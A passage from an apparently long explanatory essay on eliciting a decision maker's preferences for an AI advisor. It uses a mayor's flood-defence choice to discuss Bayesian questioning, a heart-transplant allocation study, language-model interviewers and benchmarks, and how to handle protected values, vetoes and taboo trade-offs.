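A Bayesian advisor gives each possible set of weights a probability and revises the probabilities after every answer. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, score each candidate question q by its *expected information gain*:

EIG(q) = H(w) − average of H(w | answer to q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average weights each possible answer by its probability. If the advisor thinks the mayor's rate is equally likely to be above or below $237,000, a reliable answer provides one bit of information. If it is already 90 per cent sure which side the rate is on, the answer provides only 0.47 bits on average.

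People's answers are not fully reliable, so Handa and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing x over y is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y)). The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when x leads by 1 and 95 per cent when x leads by 3. A surprising answer makes some weights less probable without ruling them out, so the advisor can recover from a mistaken answer.

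In a test with about 40 people per setting, participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one news article from each of 15 pairs. The information-gain questions improved predictions of those choices faster than either-or questions that a language model had written without the calculation. But information gain leaves out the decision itself, so the advisor might still ask whether the mayor's rate is $400,000 or $600,000 even though the wall wins at either rate.

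*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CAPE, that also uses what is known about other people. CAPE learns which preferences tend to occur together, asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest. The preferences concern how an assistant should write its answers, such as how much detail to include. With CAPE, responses matched users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a system trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE gave them different next questions 39 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 28 per cent for the other system.

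All of these users were simulated. Most of CAPE's gain came from the learned correlations, while choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation. The result is therefore a doubtful model for the mayor's advisor, because Carenini and Poole warned against using similar people's values to fill in those a person wasn't asked about. That method is reasonable for guessing how long the mayor likes her answers to be. To learn how much a flooded home matters to her, the advisor would do better to use the correlations to decide what to ask.

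### How many questions it takes

The number of questions an advisor needs to ask depends mostly on what it assumes about the person. Zilberstein and colleagues prove a result for people whose preferences obey only one rule, that more of a good thing never makes an outcome worse. Suppose someone has ten criteria and is satisfied only by certain combinations of five. There are 252 possible combinations, and the advisor can't infer from one that satisfies her whether any other would. With 20 criteria and combinations of ten, there are 184,756.

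In the proof, two people have lists of this kind, and the task is to find an outcome that satisfies both. In the worst case, this takes an amount of information proportional to the number of combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A comparison with three possible answers (x, y or a tie) supplies at most 1.58 bits, so the number of questions also grows exponentially. Learning both people's preferences in full would solve this problem, so learning them must be at least as hard.

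An additive score with straight-line values, which researchers call a *linear utility*, changes the picture because it has only one unknown weight per criterion. For d criteria and an error of at most ε, the number of weight sets that the advisor must tell apart grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). Since Q questions with three possible answers can separate at most 3^Q sets, the advisor needs roughly:

Q ≥ (d − 1) × log₃(1/ε)

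For six criteria and an error of 0.05, this comes to about 14 questions, ignoring a constant factor. No method can beat this limit for every person.

The advisor also has to choose the comparisons itself. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that a learner given comparisons that others selected can often predict further choices efficiently. For many kinds of data, though, it can't recover the weights, even from error-free answers, while a learner that picks the comparisons can recover them efficiently. An advisor that studied the mayor's past decisions might therefore predict her next one correctly and still be unable to tell her how much weight she gives to a flooded home.

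### A study of heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues tried adaptive questions on the allocation of donor hearts, where the stakes are much higher than with news articles. The United States has fewer donor hearts than patients who need them, and the allocation rules are under review. The current policy sorts patients into 68 priority tiers by medical status, blood type and distance, and then by waiting time. For lungs, the country has moved to a points system whose weights come from AHP, in which members of the public compare patient attributes such as blood type and distance.

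The researchers object that such questions are about means rather than ends. A respondent may want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing how extra points for a blood type would affect the number of deaths. The researchers therefore asked people to compare system-wide results on six criteria. In one example, option B gained 0.7 more life-years per donor heart than option A and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from poor areas. Participants could prefer either option or answer "too close to call".

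This approach also has a drawback, because someone who thinks it is wrong to pass over the sickest patient, whatever the totals, cannot express that view by comparing totals.

The algorithm has two phases:

1. The cutting phase asks up to 30 questions. Each pair of outcomes ties under weights near the centre of the remaining set and differs in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. If this pins the weights down closely enough, the interview ends.
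2. The sieving phase starts from a grid of millions of imaginary outcomes and drops those that the earlier answers have ruled out. The person sorts a small random sample of the rest by comparing pairs. The algorithm uses that order to drop every outcome that cannot be her favourite, and repeats the process until few remain. Every outcome on the grid has the same length when drawn as an arrow, so her favourite is the one that points in the same direction as her weights.

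The cutting phase is fast but can stall, while the slow sieving phase always finishes if the answers are accurate. In simulations with six criteria, randomly chosen questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. The combined algorithm needed about as many questions as the method of Ge and colleagues, which is close to the theoretical minimum. Its error was 30 per cent lower when the simulated answers were noisy.

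Twenty-six people completed the real interview. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The study averaged their weights to get one set for the group:

| Criterion | Range from worst to best | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
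| Transplant within a year of listing | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance each heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Over these ranges, one more life-year per heart is worth about as much as 3.9 percentage points of waiting-list survival. Participants' weights differed, especially for hard-to-match patients, where the standard deviation is larger than the average weight.

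Each person then answered ten more comparisons, which the algorithm picked at random and did not learn from. Each person's fitted weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers exactly, or 80.0 per cent excluding the "too close to call" answers. The figure rose to 91.2 per cent if a prediction also counted as correct when the weights put the rejected option no more than 0.1 ahead.

That tolerance is generous. Under the average weights, option B in the example above scores only about 0.08 more than option A, so either answer would pass the test, despite the 692 deaths. The exact figure is more informative. It means that the weights mispredicted about one answer in four, though in some of those cases the person might have answered differently on another day.

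The researchers also tested whether language models could predict the answers better. They gave three models the earlier answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had chosen to explain at least one choice in writing. The best result, 79.2 per cent, came from a model that was also given the person's fitted weights. The weights alone scored 82.3 per cent, but the difference is four of the 130 test answers, too few to show that the weights are better. Without the weights, no model scored above 73.1 per cent.

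Finally, the researchers trained an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019 to optimize for the average weights, then simulated it on the patients and donors of the following nine months. They compared it with the current policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life-years. The benchmark was the best allocation possible with full knowledge of who would arrive.

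| Policy | Life-years per heart | Waiting-list survival | Transplant within a year | Rate, poor areas | Rate, hard to match | Miles per heart | Share of hindsight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 4.53 | 87.3% | 45.4% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 610 | 0.66 |
| Most life-years | 10.21 | 87.4% | 47.8% | 60.8% | 56.2% | 745 | 0.92 |
| Trained on the weights | 10.10 | 87.4% | 47.5% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 731 | 0.95 |
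| Best in hindsight | 10.06 | 87.6% | 50.3% | 67.3% | 60.0% | 322 | 1.00 |

The life-years rule scores 0.92 without any interviews, so the interviews account for the last 0.03 of the rise from 0.66 to 0.95, mainly through more transplants for disadvantaged patients. Waiting-list survival has the second-largest weight but hardly varies between the policies, so the questions that established its weight barely affected the result. Zilberstein and colleagues still had a reason to ask them, because they wanted weights that officials could reuse when medicine or the supply of donors changes. The scores are also based on the participants' own weights, which the present policy was never designed to serve.

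The sample is a more serious limit. The 26 participants came from academic communities, 14 had doctorates, and 15 lived in the American Northeast. Another 22 people, almost half of those who began, quit after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. The weights therefore describe people willing to study about 50 tables of medical statistics, including the ten extra comparisons. If academics quit this often, an advisor that asks for 40 comparisons will probably lose many mayors, so it should ask only for those it needs.

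### What a linear score gives up

These small numbers of questions depend on the assumption that people add up weighted criteria. Troffaes and Sahlin call the assumptions behind the additive form "quite restrictive" and attribute its popularity to its simplicity. A linear score leaves out hard limits, such as a refusal to flood more than 500 homes. Each criterion also adds the same amount whatever happens on the others, so the score cannot represent the view of a mayor who thinks flooding is worse in a city that has just uprooted 800 households.

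Boutilier and colleagues use a more flexible form, the *generalized additive* model, which adds up scores for small groups of criteria. The mayor could have one score for flooding and relocation together and another for cost. If flooding and relocation each had three levels, the advisor would need nine values, one for each combination, instead of the two weights a linear score needs. A single group containing every criterion could represent any preferences, but the number of values needed would again grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

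Adaptive questions can lose their advantage over random ones if the advisor assumes the wrong form for a person's preferences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared the two on simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. When a simulated person followed a short series of yes-or-no rules and the advisor fitted a linear score, even the best-fitting score made many errors. When the mismatch was large, adaptive questions did no better than random ones.

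The simulations also included people who changed their minds partway through the interview. With few criteria, the Bayesian method recovered quickly and overtook random questions. With many criteria and a drastic change, adaptive questions did as badly as random ones or worse, because the advisor had based them on answers that no longer applied. Noise did less harm when people were only unsure about close calls. When their underlying weights varied from one answer to the next, adaptive questions helped only if the variation was small.

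An advisor can test for these problems as the heart study did, by ending with a few random comparisons and checking how many of the answers its estimated weights predict. If the weights mispredict many of the mayor's answers, she may be answering inconsistently, or she may not be weighing and adding. The advisor could repeat a few of the comparisons to find out which. If she gives the same answers again, more questions of the same kind won't fix the predictions, so the advisor should ask her to explain her choices.

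## Language models as interviewers

A mayor who explains her choices in her own words may tell the advisor things that a points scale can't record. She might say that flooded basements are tolerable but flooded bedrooms are not, or that she promised the harbour district nobody would have to move. Unlike older elicitation software, a language model can follow up on these remarks. The main difficulty is turning the conversation into something the advisor can calculate with.

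Suppose the mayor says that flooding matters slightly more to her than cost, and that relocation has its usual weight of 0.2. Weights of 0.41 for flooding and 0.39 for cost would fit what she said, and so would 0.42 and 0.38. With the first pair, pumps score higher than the wall, 0.590 to 0.585. With the second, the wall scores higher, 0.595 to 0.580. An advisor that picks one of these pairs makes the decision for her. It would do better to use the conversation to find out what she cares about, and then ask her directly whether sparing a home is worth more than $237,000.

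### Questions that the model writes itself

An early test of open questioning came from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They called their method *generative active task elicitation*, and it has four steps:

1. The researchers describe the subject to a language model (GPT-4) and instruct it to ask something informative but easy to answer.
2. The person answers in as much detail as she likes, and the model writes its next question with the whole conversation in view. This goes on for five minutes.
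3. The model reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the person would say yes to each of a set of new cases.
4. The person judges the same cases, and the researchers compare her answers with the estimates.

In one study, a language model tried three kinds of question: invented cases to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open questions such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would want to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

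The model's questions did better than a short paragraph that people wrote about their own preferences in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also counted how quickly the information arrived. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, and people generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing the paragraph. But on the bread question, the subject closest to a mayor's decision, the advantage over the written paragraph was too small to distinguish from chance. People's verdicts on the test cases were much the same whether they had talked to the model or written a paragraph, so the conversation did not appear to change their minds.

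In a written paragraph about email addresses, one participant said that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People sometimes state a rule and then drop it when they see a case it excludes, which is a good reason for an advisor to test stated rules against examples.

At the end of the five-minute interview, the advisor has a transcript but no weights. GPT-4 used the transcript to predict answers directly, which is fine for recommending articles. A mayor can check the scores of the wall and the pumps by hand, but she could not check such a prediction that way.

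### Values cards

A chatbot can also learn a person's criteria through conversation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a chatbot that interviews people about a specific situation and writes up what matters to them in it as a *values card*. The researchers were looking for shared values to train AI models on, but the same interview could also elicit the values of a single decision maker.

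They object that most talk of values, such as "freedom" or "tradition", is too vague to guide an advisor. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants a place that is intimate and open at the right time. Only intimacy is a value here, because the opening hours matter only as a means to meeting there. This is close to Keeney's distinction between fundamental and means objectives.

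The definition lets the interviewer ask concrete questions about choices the person has made and the part her values played in them. The chatbot also starts from a real request for advice, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. One card from these interviews replaces "freedom" with the question of whether the adviser can help her find actions that affirm her autonomy. Another replaces "tradition" with the question of whether the adviser can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate might accept both cards.

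A mayor who says she values "community" might end up with a card about whether people who have to move can stay near those they depend on. An engineer could measure that for each plan, and it could become a fourth criterion.

In a second stage, participants see two cards and say which is wiser for the situation. Klingefjord and colleagues collect these judgments in a *moral graph*. They ran the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive requests. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Many also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. These figures measure how participants felt about the process, not whether a card would predict their choices.

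The graph records which of two values is wiser, but not by how much. For the flood plan, that would be like knowing only that the mayor ranks flooding above cost, which fits the weights that favour the wall and some that favour the pumps. An advisor could use cards to draw up the criteria but would still need swings or prices to weight them.

### Criteria that the model proposes

An advisor could let a language model suggest the criteria instead of interviewing the decision maker. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for purchases, using customer reviews. The user types a goal, such as choosing printers for staff who work from home. A language model then proposes a hierarchy of criteria and fills in the pairwise comparisons that the analytic hierarchy process requires. The software cuts the reviews into short passages and matches each passage to a criterion.

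In the case studies, the model's first list covered less than 60 per cent of the review evidence and tended to miss the rare details. A procurement manager interviewed for the study had tried ChatGPT on the same task and found its reports "too generic". They mentioned reasonable prices and good quality but left out the details the manager cared about. In one example, a buyer realises that compatibility with the office's computers is essential only on reading that a printer's driver broke after a system update.

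The model also invents criteria. Wu and colleagues call these "hallucinated criteria" and leave the user to remove them. For a flood plan, a model might list "effect on tourism" because planning documents often mention it, even if the city has no tourists. A mayor would easily strike that out, but she would find it harder to reject a plausible item that nobody in the city had raised, and every item she keeps reduces the weight of the others.

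The model also fills in the comparisons, so the user's starting weights are the model's guesses. Only 57.3 per cent of the comparison tables the model generated in the paper's experiment were consistent enough to use. When a user drags a weight to a new value, the software adjusts the comparisons to keep them consistent. However, she may not drag the weights far enough from the model's guesses because of anchoring.

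CritLens deals with the gaps by showing the user the review passages that match no criterion, so she can decide whether they contain a new one. An advisor could do the same for the mayor with letters from a public consultation. But coverage measures how much people wrote about a subject, and a few residents may have written only one sentence each about something that should decide the matter. The model should still make suggestions only after the mayor has written a list.

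### Preferences that a question cannot reach

All these methods assume that the principal can answer once somebody asks the right question. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that this is realistic only for experts. A first-time buyer of hiking boots cannot say how deep the tread should be if she has never heard that depth affects which ground she can walk on safely. Their model of how people form preferences, COPREF, borrows three categories from the economics of consumer information:

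- *Search* features need only a question. Most people know their price limit.
- *Experience* features need examples. People recognise what they like when they see it, but not before.
- *Credence* features need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell fabric without learning what the difference is.

The mayor can probably name the most the city can borrow. She may not know how she feels about relocation until she has visited a district that moved. She may have no view on whether protection should fail suddenly or gradually until an engineer explains that a wall can breach without warning, whereas overloaded pumps let the water rise slowly.

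Saracay and colleagues checked the categories with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could answer the question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature, and 44 per cent asked for examples on some and explanations on others. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation.

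Any non-blank answer counted as a preference, so these percentages do not show that people would give the same answer a week later. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. An advisor therefore can't decide in advance to ask a mayor about cost but explain wildlife, because the right approach depends on what that mayor already knows.

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, COSHOP, to test whether language models help people in this way. It uses 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books). Each user represents a real customer, and the target is an item that customer bought or rated highly. Another language model plays the user and can draw only on the preferences developed so far in the conversation.

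1. The user starts with a few preferences, and the model under test talks to her for up to five turns. It can ask questions, show items and explain features.
2. The model searches the catalogue more thoroughly.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The user picks one, judging by the preferences she has by then.

The model succeeds only if the user picks the target. This table shows the success rate and the share of each user's full set of preferences that the conversation developed, averaged over the three catalogues.

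| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Preferences developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 | 29 |

The best result was 56 per cent, and poor search ability does not explain the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, compared with 27.6 per cent when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 per cent when questions alone were enough to elicit every preference and 27.7 per cent when some preferences required examples or explanations.

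The median number of explanations was zero for every model, even though the instructions included a summary of the three categories. GPT-5.2 ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns, and in a fifth of its questions it asked the user to confirm something she had already said. Several models showed example items but described only the features that the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

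Users sometimes failed to recognise the target even when it was among the five recommendations. GPT-5.2 recommended the right item of clothing 65 per cent of the time, but users picked it only 56 per cent of the time. The mayor would face the same problem if an advisor listed the best plan but had never told her about the feature that makes it best.

These tasks involve choosing products, films and books, not policies. Unlike the mayor, every simulated user has a correct answer in the catalogue. COPREF also assumes that preferences never change once formed, which makes its simulated users easier to serve than real people. The software that sorted the models' questions by feature was right only 74 per cent of the time, and newer models may do better. But the models' main weakness is that they fail to explain, and an advisor on flood defences has far more to explain than a shopping assistant.

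Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people scripted conversations and asked which response they would prefer at each stage. People with vague wishes mostly preferred questions about attributes, such as what kind of film they enjoy. As their wishes became more specific, they increasingly preferred to choose between actual items. Only 21 per cent thought that attribute questions were enough in every situation, and 25 per cent thought that choosing between items was.

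This is in tension with COPREF, which implies that people with the vaguest wishes are often the ones who need examples. The tension may be partly because almost everyone can name a type of film they like, and because Xia and colleagues measured which questions people preferred, not which ones worked better. An advisor could begin by asking the mayor about her general aims and then show her pairs of plans, as long as it explains any criterion she seems unable to judge.

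### Whether talk reveals how people decide

Some advisors might try to infer a person's weights from a long conversation about them instead of asking for the weights. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how much a model learns this way. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked each person ten open questions on fixed psychological themes, followed by three to five questions based on the answers, then wrote a summary.

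The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, adapted from classic experiments on matters such as sacrificing one person to save several or dividing money with a stranger. GPT-5 read the interviews and predicted the answers. Its accuracy depended remarkably little on what it had read:

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
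| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| The ten core answers | 0.395 |
| The whole interview | 0.400 |
| The summary only | 0.388 |

The results rule out a gain from the interview of more than about three percentage points. Among the 26 people who answered both sets of questions, the model's own follow-up questions did no better than four fixed questions the researchers wrote (accuracies of 0.402 and 0.394).

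To find the cause, Su and colleagues had a second language model check 453 wrong predictions for anything in the interview that pointed to the person's actual choice. It found nothing in 85 per cent of cases. Separately, the same model read the interviews without seeing any answers and judged which option each one favoured. It found relevant material for about half of the questions, but the option it judged that material to favour matched the person's choice only 35 per cent of the time. The most common answer among the other participants was right in 48 per cent of the same cases.

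The interviews did contain information about personality. With two guesses allowed, adding the follow-ups raised GPT-5's success at guessing a participant's self-reported Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 personality categories, from 33 to 54 per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out traits but not *decision policies*, the rules by which a person settles a particular conflict. A mayor may come across as cautious and devoted to her city, but either trait could lead her to choose the wall or the pumps.

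The sample is small, and language models did all the checking, although a model from another company produced similar results. The interview also included no questions about the conflicts in the dilemmas, so the study provides little evidence about interviews that do. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that mirror the later decision, with questions about what the person has done rather than her ideals. Their four fixed questions, including one about a forced compromise, partly fit this recommendation but still did not help.

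The heart-transplant interviews suggest that the questions have to be close to the decision. Their weights predicted about three quarters of a person's further answers, but the two results are not directly comparable, because Zilberstein and colleagues tested people on the same kind of question they had used to fit the weights. Swing weighting also asks about the decision itself.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people react to values that a model has inferred from their casual conversations. Twenty participants, all in their twenties, chatted for about a month with a chatbot named Day, whose instructions were to be a curious friend and did not mention values. A language model then used the chats to predict each participant's answers to a standard 57-item questionnaire on 19 human values, which the participants had also filled in themselves.

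On a six-point scale, the two sets of ratings matched exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing would match exactly about 17 per cent of the time. Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the chart based on their own ratings when they compared the two charts without knowing which was which. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

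The five people who preferred the model's chart had some good reasons. One had misread survey questions, and another thought she had picked the middle of the scale out of habit. People's own ratings can therefore be wrong too, and neither chart is treated as the truth in the comparison.

The error most relevant to an advisor was the model's low scoring of values that participants had not mentioned. One participant rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's reasoning, he began to agree with it and said that he just didn't think about the subject. Another gave caring for nature the top score, and the model gave it 2. If an advisor inferred the mayor's weights from her conversation, it could give a weight near zero to a subject she had not mentioned. She might accept that weight because the explanation sounded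 reasonable.

### Checking the advice after the questions

Answering an advisor's questions, even good ones, can make people less careful with the advice that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and the recommendation then followed their answers.

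Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. Every participant saw three recommendations, two of which each broke one requirement. For example, a participant who wanted to install the lock herself might be recommended a lock that suited this but would take two weeks to arrive, when the instructions required delivery in one week. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, so both groups saw recommendations of the same form and length.

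| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, requirement broken | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted unchanged, no requirement broken | 61% | 76% |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations matched people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19 to 11 per cent. Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and more satisfied, but did not report more trust in the assistant.

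Participants who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of the recommendations with an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43 per cent of those with an error elsewhere. They named the error in 23 per cent of the first kind and 37 per cent of the second. The questions were about preferences, not the requirement, but participants seem to have treated the whole subject as settled. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of seeing the answer reflected in the advice. Participants also had nothing of their own at stake, and a mayor with a budget to defend would presumably read more carefully.

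Suppose the mayor has told the advisor that the city cannot borrow more than $450m, and the advisor then spends ten minutes asking how much she cares about cost. It gives cost a weight of 0.3, as she wished, but recommends the $500m wall. The experiment suggests that she is more likely to miss that the wall exceeds the limit because they have just talked about money. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer that their questions covered, and ask users afterwards to compare the answer with their requirements. They did not test either remedy, but the first would be easy to build for a limit like this one, since ordinary software can compare 500 with 450 before the mayor sees the recommendation.

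## Ethical commitments that cannot be traded off

The mayor's borrowing limit is a practical matter, and she might raise it if a bank offered better terms. Her promise that nobody in the harbour district would have to move is an ethical commitment. If she means it literally, putting a high weight on avoiding relocation would misrepresent her view, because in any weighted sum enough money or enough homes kept dry can make up for breaking the promise.

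Psychologists call a value that people refuse to trade off a *protected value*. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposed that such values are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. This would explain why people often judge a small violation to be as bad as a large one, and why they care who commits it. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes people who think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect the forests. A mayor who thinks this way would object to moving one household as much as to moving a hundred. She might also see a difference between evicting families and failing to stop a flood that drives them out.

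Suppose the advisor tries to represent her promise by raising the relocation weight while keeping the ratio of flooding to cost the same. Pumps ranks above Wall once relocation has more than two thirds of the total weight, so the advice looks right. But at that weight, moving a household is only as bad as flooding about seven more homes a decade. If an engineer found a way to spare 1,800 homes for $100m by moving a single household, the advisor would recommend it. A relocation weight of 1 would prevent this, but flooding and cost would count for nothing, so the advisor would rate the pumps the same at ten times the price.

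### Vetoes, limits and strict priority

The alternative is to apply the commitment before any scoring. A *veto* removes every option that breaks it, and the weights rank whatever is left. With the mayor's weights of 0.5 for flooding, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for relocation, the advice depends on how she words the commitment:

| Commitment | Plans left | Advice | Homes flooded per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
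| None | Wall, Retreat, Pumps | Wall | 200 |
| Move at most 150 households | Wall, Pumps | Wall | 200 |
| Move no household | Pumps | Pumps | 2,000 |
| Move no household and flood at most 500 homes | None | None | – |

In the second row, the wall still beats the pumps, 0.675 to 0.500. The advisor has to keep the original scales, as in the tidal-barrier example. If it dropped Retreat and reset the relocation scale to run from 0 to 100 households without changing the weights, the wall's value on relocation would fall from 0.875 to 0, and the two plans would tie at 0.500.

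If the limit is 150 relocated households, a plan that relocates 151 is ruled out no matter how many homes it would protect, so the advisor should mention any plan that narrowly exceeds the limit.

With *strict priority*, also called lexicographic ordering, the advisor ranks the options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. It recommends the pumps if relocation comes first and the wall if flooding comes first. Even a small difference on the first criterion decides the ranking. With flooding first, a $5bn plan that floods 199 homes would beat the $500m wall that floods 200. Few people want to make a whole decision this way, though it can be a sensible way to rank two commitments.

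### How firm a "never" is

Since "none" and "at most 150" lead to such different plans, the advisor needs to know which one the mayor means. Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments on whether people who say "never" mean it. In the first, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as building a public water system with pipes found to contain lead. In 57 per cent of their answers, the students called the action unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify it. The students could imagine one for about half of these answers but changed only about a tenth of them.

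A later experiment with 63 people included a comparison group. Among people asked about only half of the items, the share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed at about 46 per cent on the rest. People also relaxed their rules when the risk was small. In an experiment on genetically engineered wheat, participants who had rejected any harm approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but in 8 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten.

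Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest using counterexamples and small risks, as a kind of "cognitive therapy", to help people admit trade-offs so that public surveys can count their values.

The evidence that these commitments are "weakly held" is limited. The participants, mostly students, had made no promises to anyone. Before asking for counterexamples, the interviewer told them that some of their answers might not really be protected values, which hinted at the expected reply. Baron and Leshner also acknowledge that people may treat a one-in-ten-million risk as zero, so accepting it would not show that they had abandoned the rule. Some commitments seem more stable than ordinary preferences. Tanner and Medin (2004) found in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* that describing the same environmental outcomes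 as gains or as losses did not affect the choices of people with strong protected values, but clearly affected the choices of people with few protected values.

If a survey averages many people's answers, one infinite answer makes the average infinite, so its designers have a reason to want a finite number from everyone. An advisor that serves one mayor doesn't need to average across people, and it can calculate with a veto as easily as with a weight.

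### Prices that people refuse to name

Pressing decision makers for weights can also do harm, because merely comparing some values with others is offensive. For example, someone who puts a price on a friendship is already less of a friend. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as infinitely significant, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A choice between a sacred value and money is a *taboo trade-off*, while a choice between two sacred values is a *tragic trade-off*.

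In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director named Robert. In the taboo version, he could spend $1m on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two dying boys. Participants' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on how long he took to decide. When he chose to save the boy in the taboo version, outrage averaged 1.51 if he decided quickly and 3.43 if he thought for a long time. In the tragic version, outrage was lower after long thought, averaging 3.18 against 4.37 for a quick decision.

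An advisor that asks the mayor how much money would justify evicting a family is therefore asking for something that she, and any voter who later reads the transcript, may find shameful. Her swing weights implied that moving a household was as bad as spending about $333,000. If she recoils at this figure, she may be objecting to putting any price on an eviction, and in that case asking her to adjust the amount would make things worse. Asking might also distort her later answers. In another of the experiments, mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to join a campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had just judged taboo trades. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to cleanse themselves.

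People disagree about which trades are taboo. Libertarian students in that experiment were barely annoyed by the sale of votes or body organs, while Marxists disliked even some routine purchases. So the advisor can't know in advance which criteria a particular mayor will refuse to trade off against others.

The advisor can instead compare families with families. This is also more accurate for the choice between the wall and the pumps, because the wall costs more, and the city would be moving 100 households to keep 1,800 homes dry, not to save money. Retreat, however, would move 700 more households and flood 200 more homes than the wall, and the city's only gain would be $200m. The advisor should say so plainly, because *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone rewords it as a tragic or routine one. By describing the choice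 tactfully, the advisor could talk the mayor out of her promise without giving her any reason to break it.

### Testing a commitment without wearing it down

An advisor could test the mayor's commitment in four steps:

1. Ask what it covers. It might forbid only eviction, or also payments to families who are willing to leave. If it covers families whom floods drive out, the pumps might break it too.
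2. Ask how firm it is, and offer several answers of equal standing. When Baron and Leshner did this with 50 people, they chose "I cannot imagine any situations in which this is acceptable" in 38 per cent of cases. In 28 per cent, they said the action was wrong as a general rule but allowed exceptions. In 9 per cent, they said that real exceptions exist but people cannot recognise them, so it is best never to act. The advisor should treat that last answer as a veto, since the person giving it doesn't trust anyone to judge the exceptions.
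3. Ask once about a small case, such as moving one household to spare 1,800 homes. If the mayor would accept this, ask where her limit lies. If she refuses, record the veto and stop.
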